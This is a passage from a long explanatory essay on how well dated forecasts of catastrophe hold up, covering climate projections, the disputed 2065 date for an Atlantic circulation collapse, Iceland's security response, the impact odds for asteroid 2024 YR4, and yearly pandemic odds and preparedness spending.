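A temperature projection combines a climate model with an assumption about future emissions, and either can be wrong. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by comparing how much each model warmed for a given increase in trapped heat with how much the real world warmed. On that test, 14 of the 17 models matched observations. James Hansen of NASA, for example, projected too much warming in 1988, partly because he expected more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than people emitted. With the actual amounts, his model comes close to the observed warming.

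This record is much better than that of most political or technological forecasts, and the scientists did not achieve it by extending a trend. The world had cooled slightly between the 1940s and 1970, so the two simple baselines that beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the recent trend, would have missed the warming that followed.

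Later checks broadly agree. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63% to 83% were accurate, depending on the test. But about a fifth of the models that scientists built for the IPCC's 2021 report warmed faster than other evidence supports, and the panel gave those less weight. Models are also less reliable for single years. Few scientists expected 2023 to be as hot as it was, and researchers debated the causes for the next two years.

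### Why the consequences are harder to date

Global temperature is about as predictable as anything on this scale can be. It depends on the balance between heat arriving from the sun and heat escaping to space, and averaging over the whole planet removes most of the noise. Human carbon dioxide emissions also change slowly, and their total has grown by only 0.3% a year over the past decade. Getting emissions wrong by 10% for ten years would put a temperature forecast off by about 0.02 °C.

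Few of these advantages apply to estimating how warming affects people. A heatwave kills more people in a city without air conditioning or warnings, and how many cities will have them in 2050 depends on wealth and politics. Deaths are hard to count even afterwards. For the summer of 2026 in Europe, the WMO's preliminary figure is more than 30,000 deaths from heat, drought and fires, while researchers cited in Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) estimate 50,000 from heat alone. Economists' estimates of what 3 °C of warming would cost range from a few percent of the world's income to a fifth or more.

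Dated predictions of climate change's social consequences have done badly. In 2005 the United Nations University warned that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. When 2010 came, nobody could show whether those refugees existed, because families who leave a failing farm usually have several reasons and governments don't record which one decided it. Some physical consequences are also hard to date, including the possible collapse of the Atlantic's circulation, but scientists at least agree on how to recognise that collapse if it happens.

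### A target for 2050 and budgets for five years

Britain is the clearest case of a government acting on the IPCC's dates. Within days of the 2018 report, ministers asked their official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether to tighten the country's climate target. In June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement. The date is precise, but so distant that hardly any of the politicians who approved it will have to answer for the result.

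A date for net zero also leaves much of the warming undecided, because paths that meet the same date can have different total emissions. If the world's emissions fall in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2050, they total about 520 billion tonnes and add about 0.23 °C of warming. If they instead stay level until 2040 and then fall to zero by 2050, they total about 820 billion tonnes and add 0.37 °C.

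Britain had already dealt with this problem in the Climate Change Act of 2008. The Act requires governments to set carbon budgets, which are legal caps on the country's total emissions over five years. Parliament approves each cap about twelve years before it starts, so that companies can plan beyond the next election. The Climate Change Committee reports on progress every year, and ministers have to reply. Campaigners can also go to court, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful.

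Britain met its first three carbon budgets, for 2008 to 2022, and its emissions are now about half what they were in 1990. The Act's contribution is uncertain. The financial crisis made the first budget easy to meet, and cheap gas and a carbon tax drove coal out of the power stations. The budgets also exclude emissions from making imported goods. In 2020 Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries and found that each new climate law lowered emissions per unit of economic output by about 0.8% a year in its first three years and 1.8% a year after that. They counted climate laws of every kind, so their result supports legislating but can't show that five-year budgets work better than a distant target.

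Near targets have a weakness, because governments can visibly miss them. In 2019 Scotland promised to cut emissions by 75% by 2030, with a legal target for every year. It missed eight of twelve annual targets, and in 2024 the government scrapped the 2030 goal. It kept its promise of net zero by 2045 and replaced the annual targets with five-year emissions budgets. In 2023 the British government also moved its ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and the next government moved it back to 2030. Ministers can easily change a date that would soon cost voters money, and they have less reason to abandon a 2050 target because doing so saves voters almost nothing.

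### What happened to commitments as the limit slipped

To follow the IPCC's 2018 path, the world would now have to halve its carbon dioxide emissions in four years, a cut of about 17% a year. The pandemic, which closed much of the world economy, cut fossil emissions by about 5% in 2020.

UNEP responded by changing the path. Its 2026 assessment asks for cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. In eight years the deadline for a 45% cut has therefore moved back by five years, and countries now measure the cut from a higher starting point. UNEP used to compare governments' pledges with a path that stayed close to 1.5 °C. It now uses one that passes the limit and returns to it by 2100 with about a 50% chance, and this change makes the shortfall look smaller. According to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap in 2035 between the new path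 and countries' most ambitious pledges is 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. Against the old path it would have been 25 billion.

Pledges fall short of either path. Under the Paris Agreement, governments are supposed to submit stronger pledges every five years, and about two-thirds of countries have done so in the latest round. If fully carried out, these would cut emissions by 11% to 15% by 2035. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that every five years at today's emissions adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming, consistent with the budget arithmetic. A global alliance of banks that had promised to reach net zero closed in October 2025, and the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

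It would be hard to show that missing the limit caused any of these retreats, since energy prices and elections explain them at least as well. UN agencies also disagree on how to describe the miss. On 21 October 2026, UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe, ran a headline in *Climate* (2026) calling the 1.5 °C goal "no longer viable". The same day, UNEP said the Paris goals were still within reach.

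UNEP can say so because its new path allows for a return to 1.5 °C by 2100. In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues warned against aiming at the end of the century. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* explains that such strategies can permit dangerous warming in the next few decades and rely on removing the carbon dioxide later. The Global Carbon Project estimates that all new removal technologies, excluding tree planting, now offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions a year.

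## Disputed dates for the collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north from the tropics. In the far north the water loses heat to the air, grows denser, sinks, and flows back south thousands of metres down. Keating reports in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* that the flow averages about 17 sverdrups (17 million cubic metres of water a second) and moves as much heat as a million power stations produce. That heat helps keep northern Europe's winters mild.

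Climate change weakens the circulation by warming the North Atlantic and diluting it with rain and melting ice, because warmer, fresher water sinks less easily. A slower current also carries less salt north, which weakens it further. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a circulation can settle into either a strong or a weak state. Past a tipping point it would shift to the weak state, and returning to the original conditions would not restore the strong one.

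Keating describes a simulation with moderate emissions in which the coldest spells after a collapse approach −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo, although the world as a whole is warmer than today. Tropical rain belts would shift, southern Europe would become drier, and farmers might have to stop growing crops across much of Britain. This would be catastrophic for some countries but would not end humanity. It would take decades or a century, unlike the sudden freeze in the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*.

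Researchers use "collapse" for two events. Some mean the moment when the circulation passes its tipping point, which people might not notice at the time. Others mean the shutdown that follows, which they often define as a flow below 6 sverdrups. The shutdown could come a century after the tipping point.

### How two researchers arrived at 2065

The best-known date comes from *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), in which climate physicist Peter Ditlevsen and statistician Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the circulation would pass its tipping point.

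Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used monthly sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. A weaker current brings less heat there. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the world's average rise in sea temperature, reasoning that northern seas warm faster than average.

The Ditlevsens then looked for signs that the current was becoming less stable. Like a marble in a bowl that is slowly flattening, a current that is losing stability is pushed further by the same disturbances and takes longer to recover. In a temperature record, the wider swings appear as higher variance and the slower recovery as higher autocorrelation, meaning that each month resembles the one before more closely. They measured both within a sliding 50-year window, and both were clearly above their earlier level in windows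 centred on about 1970 or later.

To turn these signs into a date, they assumed that the strength of the current, X, follows this equation:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

Here λ is the pressure on the current, A and m are constants, and σ dB adds random shocks. While λ is below zero, the current settles at a strength of m + √(|λ|/A), and after a small shock it returns there at a rate of 2√(A|λ|). As λ rises towards zero, the current settles at a lower strength and recovers more slowly. At zero it no longer has a stable strength and collapses. Slower recovery increases the variance of the current's strength, so the observed variance indicates how far λ is from zero.

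The Ditlevsens assumed that λ held steady until 1924 and has risen in a straight line since. Extending the line fitted to the sliding-window estimates gave a tipping date of 2057. Fitting the equation to the whole record at once, which they consider more accurate, gave 2065. To estimate the uncertainty, they generated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted equation and dated the tipping point in each. The middle 95% of those dates ran from 2037 to 2109.

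The paper, published in July 2023, gave a range of 2025 to 2095. In *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, Scimex told journalists that the current could shut down "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095". Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) reported in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* that a coding error had made the estimate eight years too early. The journal published a formal *Author Correction* in August 2025.

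### An equation without a collapse

The Ditlevsens tested one of their own choices by subtracting global warming once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice. This moved their estimated collapse date from 2065 to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' whole-record method on artificial data from a system that cannot tip. The method should have given no date, but it gave one every time because its equation always has a tipping point and the calculation only estimates when it occurs.

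Ben-Yami and colleagues also applied the method to other records of sea temperature. Early measurements were sparse, and the compilers of each record fill the gaps differently. In the record the Ditlevsens used, this smooths the early decades, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. The method gave a date after 3000 with another record, and after 4700 with one that used a different indirect measure of the current. Once Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for these uncertainties, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

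The straight-line assumption is also doubtful. The Ditlevsens defended it by noting that the logarithm of carbon dioxide in the air has risen roughly in a straight line since industrialisation. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this trend would continue only in SSP5-8.5, a high-coal scenario that researchers have since dropped.

In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) added one term to the equation. Their version can have a tipping point but doesn't need one. It fits the temperature record at least as well as the original and scores better on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. When they extended it into the future, the modelled current weakened smoothly without collapsing.

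They then used this equation to generate 1,000 artificial records without a collapse and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The method still predicted collapses, mostly around the middle of this century. About three-quarters of the records also showed warning signs under the Ditlevsens' test. The real temperature record would therefore look much the same whether or not a collapse was coming, which is the strongest reason to set the 2065 date aside.

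Other methods that agree on the date don't make it reliable if they start from the same kind of data. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024), researchers trained a neural network on a similar temperature record and got a range of 2040 to 2066. They too had to assume how the pressure on the current would grow.

### What the 95% meant

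Much of the Ditlevsens' precision came from a penalty in their calculation that discouraged small values of the constant A. Without it, Morr and colleagues got a 95% interval of 2042 to 2834 with the original code and 2042 to 5108 with their own improved version. Removing the penalty barely changed the early end of the interval but moved the late end by centuries or millennia.

Readers, and sometimes the Ditlevsens themselves, also misread the 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true date. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If scientists could apply the procedure to many records from the same kind of system, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true date.

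Suppose scientists studied 100 oceans, only 50 of which had a tipping date. A method that gave an interval for every ocean, and was right 95% of the time for those with a date, would be right for about 47 of the 100. If only 10 oceans had a date, it would be right for 9 or 10. To say how likely a collapse is between 2037 and 2109, one must judge, before looking at the data, how likely each date is and how likely it is that there is no date. Morr and colleagues did a version of this within the Ditlevsens' own equation, starting from no strong view about the date but still assuming that a tipping point exists. Their median was 2122, with a 95% range of 2055 to 2512.

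The original procedure's 95% intervals also missed the true date more than the allowed 5% of the time. In one simulation, the true date was 2174, but about 15% of the intervals ended in 2109 or earlier.

The Ditlevsens answered some early critics in a 2023 interview with The Conversation, before either of these papers appeared. Susanne Ditlevsen said people had misread the interval as if every year in it were equally likely. She called a collapse in 2025 "highly unlikely" and put the highest risk around mid-century. Her answer still treats the interval as a spread of probabilities. She also said the result was not final, because the data were noisy and indirect. According to the paper, the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work, and the collapse might be only partial. The corrected version still puts the collapse around mid-century.

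Ben-Yami and colleagues think the current has probably become less stable, but they doubt that anyone can convert this into a date. Other specialists have less trust in the warning signs themselves. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report on a June workshop of 61 experts, who broadly agreed that such signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. One difficulty is that the circulation may weaken in stages as sinking stops in one region after another. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, simulated two such regions and found it hard to tell from the signals whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when.

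### What climate models give instead

Climate models calculate the currents from physical laws, so nobody has to assume a tipping point in advance. But many scientists think the models make the Atlantic circulation too stable, and most of the models leave out meltwater from Greenland. In 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

Two studies from 2025 support the IPCC's judgment. Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme warming or large amounts of fresh water in 34 climate models, and found a collapse this century unlikely because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. David Bonan and colleagues compared the models with observations and projected that the current would weaken by 18% to 43% by 2100.

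Most model runs stop in 2100, however, because longer ones take too much computing time. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, examined 20 runs that continue to 2300 or 2500. The deep northern current shut down in all nine models with high emissions and in two of nine with low emissions. Before every shutdown, the deep mixing of water in the northern seas had collapsed around the middle of this century.

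They also noticed that whenever the current fell below about 10 sverdrups by 2100, it later shut down. Applying this rule to models that stop in 2100, they estimated that the current would shut down by 2300 in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with medium emissions and 25% with low emissions. Their closing paragraph originally gave lower figures for high and medium emissions, which Drijfhout (2025) corrected a month later in *Corrigendum*. The percentages are shares of model runs. They would be probabilities for the real ocean only if the models were an unbiased sample of the ways it could behave, but the models share many weaknesses.

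These results are compatible with a low risk of collapse before 2100, because the current could pass its tipping point this century and shut down in the next. Stefan Rahmstorf, who worked on the study, says in a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) that currents in the models shut down completely 50 to 100 years after the tipping point. René van Westen, another researcher on the study, told Keating that a simulated current might still flow at 12 sverdrups in 2100 while already collapsing.

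The timing of the tipping point depends on how fast the world warms. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) puts the start of collapse at around 2.5 °C of warming, which the world could reach in about 2060. An earlier estimate put the threshold at 4 °C. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate it would reach 2.5 °C in about 2067, and at 0.15 °C a decade in about 2100. Slower warming might also raise the threshold, because the current would have more time to adjust. Unlike the Ditlevsens' estimate, the 2026 estimate shows how much time governments could gain by cutting emissions.

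Scientists disagree about how much it matters that the models omit meltwater from Greenland. PIK's statement says this water would probably push the system further towards shutdown. Two recent modelling papers report milder outcomes: *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* and *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*.

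### How "51% weaker" became a 50% chance

In April 2026 Valentin Portmann, Didier Swingedouw and colleagues published an estimate of how much the current will weaken. Models disagree widely, and their average is a 32% loss by 2100 with medium emissions, plus or minus 37 percentage points. The team gave more weight to the models that best match observed temperatures, saltiness and currents, and got a loss of 51%, plus or minus 8 points. The narrow range depends on their method. Bonan's team also used observations but got a loss of 18% to 43%, and Swingedouw acknowledged on a European Geosciences Union blog that the choice of ocean regions was partly subjective.

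Several news reports turned this loss of strength into a probability. The geographer David Armstrong McKay traces how this happened in *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?*, on climatetippingpoints.info. The Guardian had quoted Rahmstorf as saying that a shutdown was more than 50% likely, a personal judgment based on several studies. Channel 4 News then told viewers that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown by the end of the century at over 50%, combining Rahmstorf's probability with the end date of Portmann's study. The Independent called a collapse "almost inevitable", which Portmann's study did not show either. CNN correctly reported that the current was on course to slow by more than half.

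A similar figure had already appeared in 2025, when van Westen told The Maritime Executive that the risk of passing a tipping point by 2100 was over 50% with middling emissions. The table lists the four numbers separately.

| Figure | What it refers to | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | How much weaker the current becomes, according to Portmann's team | 2100 |
| Over 50% | Chance of passing the tipping point, according to van Westen | 2100 |
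| 37% | Share of model runs that shut down, according to Drijfhout and colleagues | 2300 |
| Over 50% | Chance of shutdown, according to Rahmstorf | No date |

The first three figures assume moderate emissions. Only Rahmstorf's figure gives the chance of a shutdown in the real ocean, and it has no date.

Attention to collapse can also hide the better-supported forecast that the current will weaken. The experts at the June workshop agreed on this more strongly than on almost anything else. In Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*, the oceanographer María Paz Chidichimo says that changes in the current already have economic effects, and that focusing too heavily on collapse may not help.

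### Iceland's decision

Iceland acted without waiting for a date. Withers and Jacobsen reported in *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse* (November 2025) that the government had made the possible collapse a national security concern. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, said it was the first climate phenomenon that officials had formally brought before the National Security Council as a potential existential threat. Here "existential" refers to the survival of Iceland, a country of about 400,000 people.

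Jóhannsson justified the decision by citing the harm a collapse would do. Sea ice could block shipping, and extreme weather could ruin the farming and fishing on which Iceland depends. "We cannot afford to wait for definitive, long-term research before acting," he said. The decision put ministries on alert and required them to coordinate. They began to work on a disaster preparedness policy and to assess the risks to energy, food, infrastructure and transport.

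A year later, the results are mostly plans and studies. On 15 October 2026, officials from across the government practised responding to a collapse (Phelan 2026, *Iceland Is War-Gaming an Ocean Current Collapse*). Participants warned of "severe social and economic consequences", according to Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse* (2026). Teige (2026) reports in *Iceland Puts More Money Into Ocean Monitoring* that scientists have delivered preliminary findings, but that the government still cannot say what a collapse would cost.

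These steps are cheap and worth taking whether the tipping point comes in 2050, in 2150 or never. Bigger decisions will be harder without a date. A harbour that Iceland builds in 2035 may still be in use in 2085, and engineers would need to know whether to design it for sea ice.

Planning also does nothing to prevent a collapse. Páll Gunnarsson, who runs a think tank on climate tipping points, argues in *Iceland and the AMOC* that a country that calls a threat existential should not respond with ordinary caution. He wants Iceland to lead research into reflecting sunlight away from Earth, which might partly stabilise the current. But some models suggest that reflecting sunlight would work only if it began soon, and he puts the lead time at one or two decades. Gunnarsson also cites a "25–70% chance of collapse", a figure that appears to come from reading Drijfhout's shares of model runs as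 probabilities.

### How other governments read the same science

Withers and Jacobsen also asked other northern European governments what they were doing. Britain said it was following reports that an abrupt collapse was unlikely this century, and was spending more than £81 million on research into when parts of the climate might reach tipping points. Its research agency ARIA helped fund the critique by Morr and colleagues, who advise scientists not to give the public or policymakers any time frame for a collapse. In Ireland, the weather service had briefed the prime minister and a parliamentary committee. Norway wanted more research before deciding whether to treat a collapse as a security risk.

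Britain and Iceland can both cite the evidence accurately. A shutdown before 2100 looks unlikely, but the tipping point could still come within a few decades. To prevent a shutdown, emissions cuts have to come before the tipping point, whereas farmers and engineers would have some of the decades after it to adapt. A government that asks only whether the current will collapse by 2100 could conclude that it has plenty of time, even if it is about to lose the chance to prevent the collapse.

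In December 2026, after the Icelandic exercise, the Norwegian businessman Jens Ulltveit-Moe (2026) asked in *Island øver på det utenkelige* whether his own government was as well prepared as Iceland's.

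## An asteroid with a date and a pandemic without one

Early in 2025, astronomers knew the exact day on which the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth, 22 December 2032, and thought it would probably miss. The asteroid is about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city or devastate a region but not to threaten civilization. Specialists are almost sure that another pandemic is coming, but they cannot say in which decade.

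### How an orbit gives an exact day

A telescope in Chile first detected 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Its orbit takes almost exactly four years and comes very close to Earth's. Earth reaches that part of its orbit in late December each year, so the two can collide only then. The asteroid would return in December 2028, when it would miss by millions of kilometres, and again in December 2032.

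Astronomers did not know whether the asteroid would arrive at the same moment as Earth at the point where their orbits cross. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so small timing errors matter. Astronomers work out an orbit by measuring an asteroid's position against the stars, and every measurement is slightly off. An error of ten minutes in the asteroid's orbital period grows to twenty after two orbits, enough to turn a hit into a miss.

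### Why the odds rose before they vanished

Three centres, at NASA, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy, calculated the odds separately. The table gives NASA's figures, mostly from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned from a visiting Air Force colonel.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
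| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The odds rose because better measurements had narrowed the asteroid's possible paths and Earth was still among them, not because the asteroid had become more dangerous. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth blocks about 13,000 kilometres of that line, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero. ESA (2025) explained this on the day of the peak and warned that the odds might keep rising before they fell.

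Most asteroids that cause alarm will follow the same course. Of 100 asteroids with a true 3% chance of impact, about 97 will miss, and their odds will eventually collapse. The odds for the rest will climb to 100%. An asteroid at 1.3% has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%. If it reached 10% more often than that, and then hit one time in ten, its overall chance of hitting would be more than 1.3%.

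Richard Binzel, who devised the scale astronomers use for asteroid threats, told CNN that any number between zero and one "is just the space of your uncertainty", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* reports. An asteroid's orbit either meets Earth or does not, and measurements will eventually show which. No measurement available today can show whether a nuclear war or a pandemic will happen.

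### The Torino scale and the thresholds for action

Binzel's scale, the Torino scale, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. NASA's *Torino Scale* defines level 3, which 2024 YR4 reached, as at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area. Level 10 is a certain collision that might threaten the future of civilization. The time remaining does not affect an asteroid's rating, but it does affect the accompanying advice. At level 3, an encounter merits attention from the public and officials if it is less than ten years away.

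The only other asteroid to reach level 3 or above in the past 25 years was Apophis, which is more than five times as wide. Its odds of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7% in December 2004, and astronomers used old telescope images to rule out that impact within days.

Governments had no agreed procedure for a case like Apophis. They have since set up the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which brings together space agencies. The two groups settled in advance when each should act, and SMPAG lists the thresholds:

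| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Governments prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

Missions have a longer horizon and a lower threshold than evacuation plans because a spacecraft has a longer lead time.

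### What the agencies did

On 27 January 2025 the three centres agreed that the odds had passed 1%. NASA told other American agencies the next day, and on 29 January IAWN sent its first formal warning outside an exercise. The United Nations passed it to member states on 30 January. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN agreed to notify governments again if the odds rose above 10% or fell below 1%, or if they were still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN, 2025).

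The response depended on very few people. When wildfires closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January, one analyst kept its calculations going from Idaho. Astronomers also lacked the Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020. Ordinary telescopes took two months to pin down the orbit, which Borzych reports Arecibo could have done within a week of the discovery.

The threshold for planning a mission had probably been met too, though the asteroid's size was still uncertain. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the group concluded on 5–6 February that it was too early for immediate action. The group planned to look again around the end of April, when astronomers would have almost all the data they could get before 2028. NASA also chose to wait, reasoning that this would lose little time.

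According to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, computer simulations suggest that ramming a 90-metre asteroid with one spacecraft would work, but the small change in course would take ten years to carry it clear of Earth. The top estimate for the size of 2024 YR4 was then 90 metres, and less than eight years remained before its possible impact. A smaller asteroid would have been easier to move or break up. Patrick Michel, who sits on IAWN's steering committee, told the magazine that a mission was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He said that specialists had not really told the public this because they were fairly sure the risk would disappear.

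If the odds had stayed at a few percent, governments would have had to choose between paying for a mission that was probably unnecessary and waiting until 2028, which would have left four and a half years before the possible impact. Waiting in February was reasonable because new data were due within weeks. By May, waiting would have been a gamble, even though the date was exact.

### The Moon, and what the public heard

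The measurements that ruled out an Earth impact left a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day. An impact there could have thrown debris at satellites, but nobody had instructed IAWN or NASA's planetary defence office to watch for lunar impacts. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report ruling out the impact two years early. They photographed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground.

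Before the new images, the standard deviation of the asteroid's predicted position was 23,000 kilometres. The positions that would mean a hit on the Moon filled a band about 2,600 kilometres wide, less than half a standard deviation from the middle of the predicted range, so the chance of a hit was about 4%. The new images cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres and put the band about 28 standard deviations from the middle, which reduced the chance to practically zero. The asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and it has no chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years.

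Borzych judges the public messages a success, and most news reports were accurate. However, one newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the possible impact zone, and the redrawn zone crossed countries that were never at risk. Smaller papers copied the map. Journalists often asked why the odds kept changing. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA's staff needed higher-level approval even to summarise figures that were already on its website, so ESA published sooner. Borzych suggests approving basic facts for release in advance.

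The review draws mainly on people who ran the response, so its verdict on their messages is not independent. It also does not settle whether officials should have said how tight a mission's schedule would be. Officials avoided needless alarm, but taxpayers might have had to pay for that mission with little warning.

### "Not if but when" before Covid-19

In the years before 2020, officials warned confidently that a pandemic would come but didn't say when. In November 2005, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Lee Jong-wook, said that nobody knew when a flu pandemic would come, "but we do know that it will happen". President George W. Bush had said something similar a few days earlier, using the milder phrase "at some point". On 11 March 2019 a later WHO head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said of influenza, "The question is not if we will have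 another pandemic, but when." Exactly one year later he described Covid-19 as a pandemic.

The forecast is less impressive than it looks because he had put no time limit on it, and a pandemic in 2040 would have confirmed it just as well. The disease was also not influenza, which mattered in Britain because officials had planned mainly for flu. In its 2017 risk register, the government expected an outbreak of a new disease other than flu to kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in the country. In 2024 the official inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an error that a firmer date would not have corrected.

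### Yearly odds from four centuries of epidemics

Pandemics are frequent enough for researchers to estimate their yearly odds from history. The simplest way is to count them. The flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, plus Covid-19, make five in about 125 years, or a 4% chance each year. At that rate, there is a 56% chance of another within 20 years.

Counting pandemics gives the mild one of 2009 the same weight as the disaster of 1918. In 2021 Marco Marani, Gabriel Katul, William Pan and Anthony Parolari used a record of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the odds of an epidemic by its severity. They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning the share of the world's population it killed per year, and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about a fifth as likely.

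| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Count since 1900 | Any pandemic | 4% |
| British risk register, 2015 | Flu pandemic | 1% to 13% |
| Marani's team, 2021 | As intense as Covid-19 | about 0.65% |
| Center for Global Development, 2021 | As deadly as Covid-19 | 2.5% to 3.3% |
| Marani's team, 2021 | As intense as the 1918 flu | 0.25% |

The Center for Global Development gave its estimate as a yearly rate, and Marani's team estimated that a pandemic like the 1918 flu occurs once in 400 years. The other two published estimates had to be converted to yearly rates. Britain's register gave a range of 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 for the next five years, which is so wide that almost any record of pandemics would fit it. Marani's team put the chance of living through a pandemic like Covid-19 at about 38%, or 0.65% a year over a 73-year life. News reports usually quoted 2% a year, which is close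 to what the team's figures give if the risk triples in the coming decades. The team thought that possible as people come into more contact with animals that carry new diseases.

The estimates for another Covid-19 therefore differ about fivefold. Early records are patchy, and most come from before vaccines and antibiotics, when the same germ would have killed more people. They also include no engineered viruses, so they may understate future risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave an engineered pathogen a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.8%. Such a pandemic would be about fifty times as deadly as Covid-19, which killed about 0.2% of humanity by the end of 2021. Recorded pandemics have been terrible but not existential, and estimates of worse ones depend mostly on judgment.

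### Panic and neglect

These odds are vague but high enough to justify a good deal of spending. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. At 0.65% a year, the average yearly loss is about $90 billion, and at 2.5% it is about $345 billion. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparedness at about $31 billion a year. That spending would pay for itself if it prevented about a third of the losses at the lower rate, or a tenth at the higher one, without counting deaths.

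Governments have instead spent heavily during each outbreak and cut back afterwards, a cycle that health officials call "panic and neglect". The American record is the easiest to follow:

| Outbreak | Money from Congress | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SARS (2003) and bird flu | About $6 billion for flu in 2005–06 | Yearly grants to health departments kept shrinking |
| Influenza, 2009 | $7.7 billion | The national stockpile did not replace most of the 85 million masks it gave out |
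| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion | As money for work abroad ran out, officials planned to cut it back from 49 countries to 10 |
| Covid-19 | Trillions, mostly economic relief | Congress did not fund a $65 billion preparedness plan |

The grants in the first row help states detect and respond to emergencies. Congress raised them to about $940 million after the anthrax attacks of 2001. By 2019 they had fallen to $675 million, about half the earlier amount after inflation. A stockpile or a trained laboratory loses value every year it goes unfunded, so money that arrives during an outbreak buys much less protection than the same amount spread over the years before.

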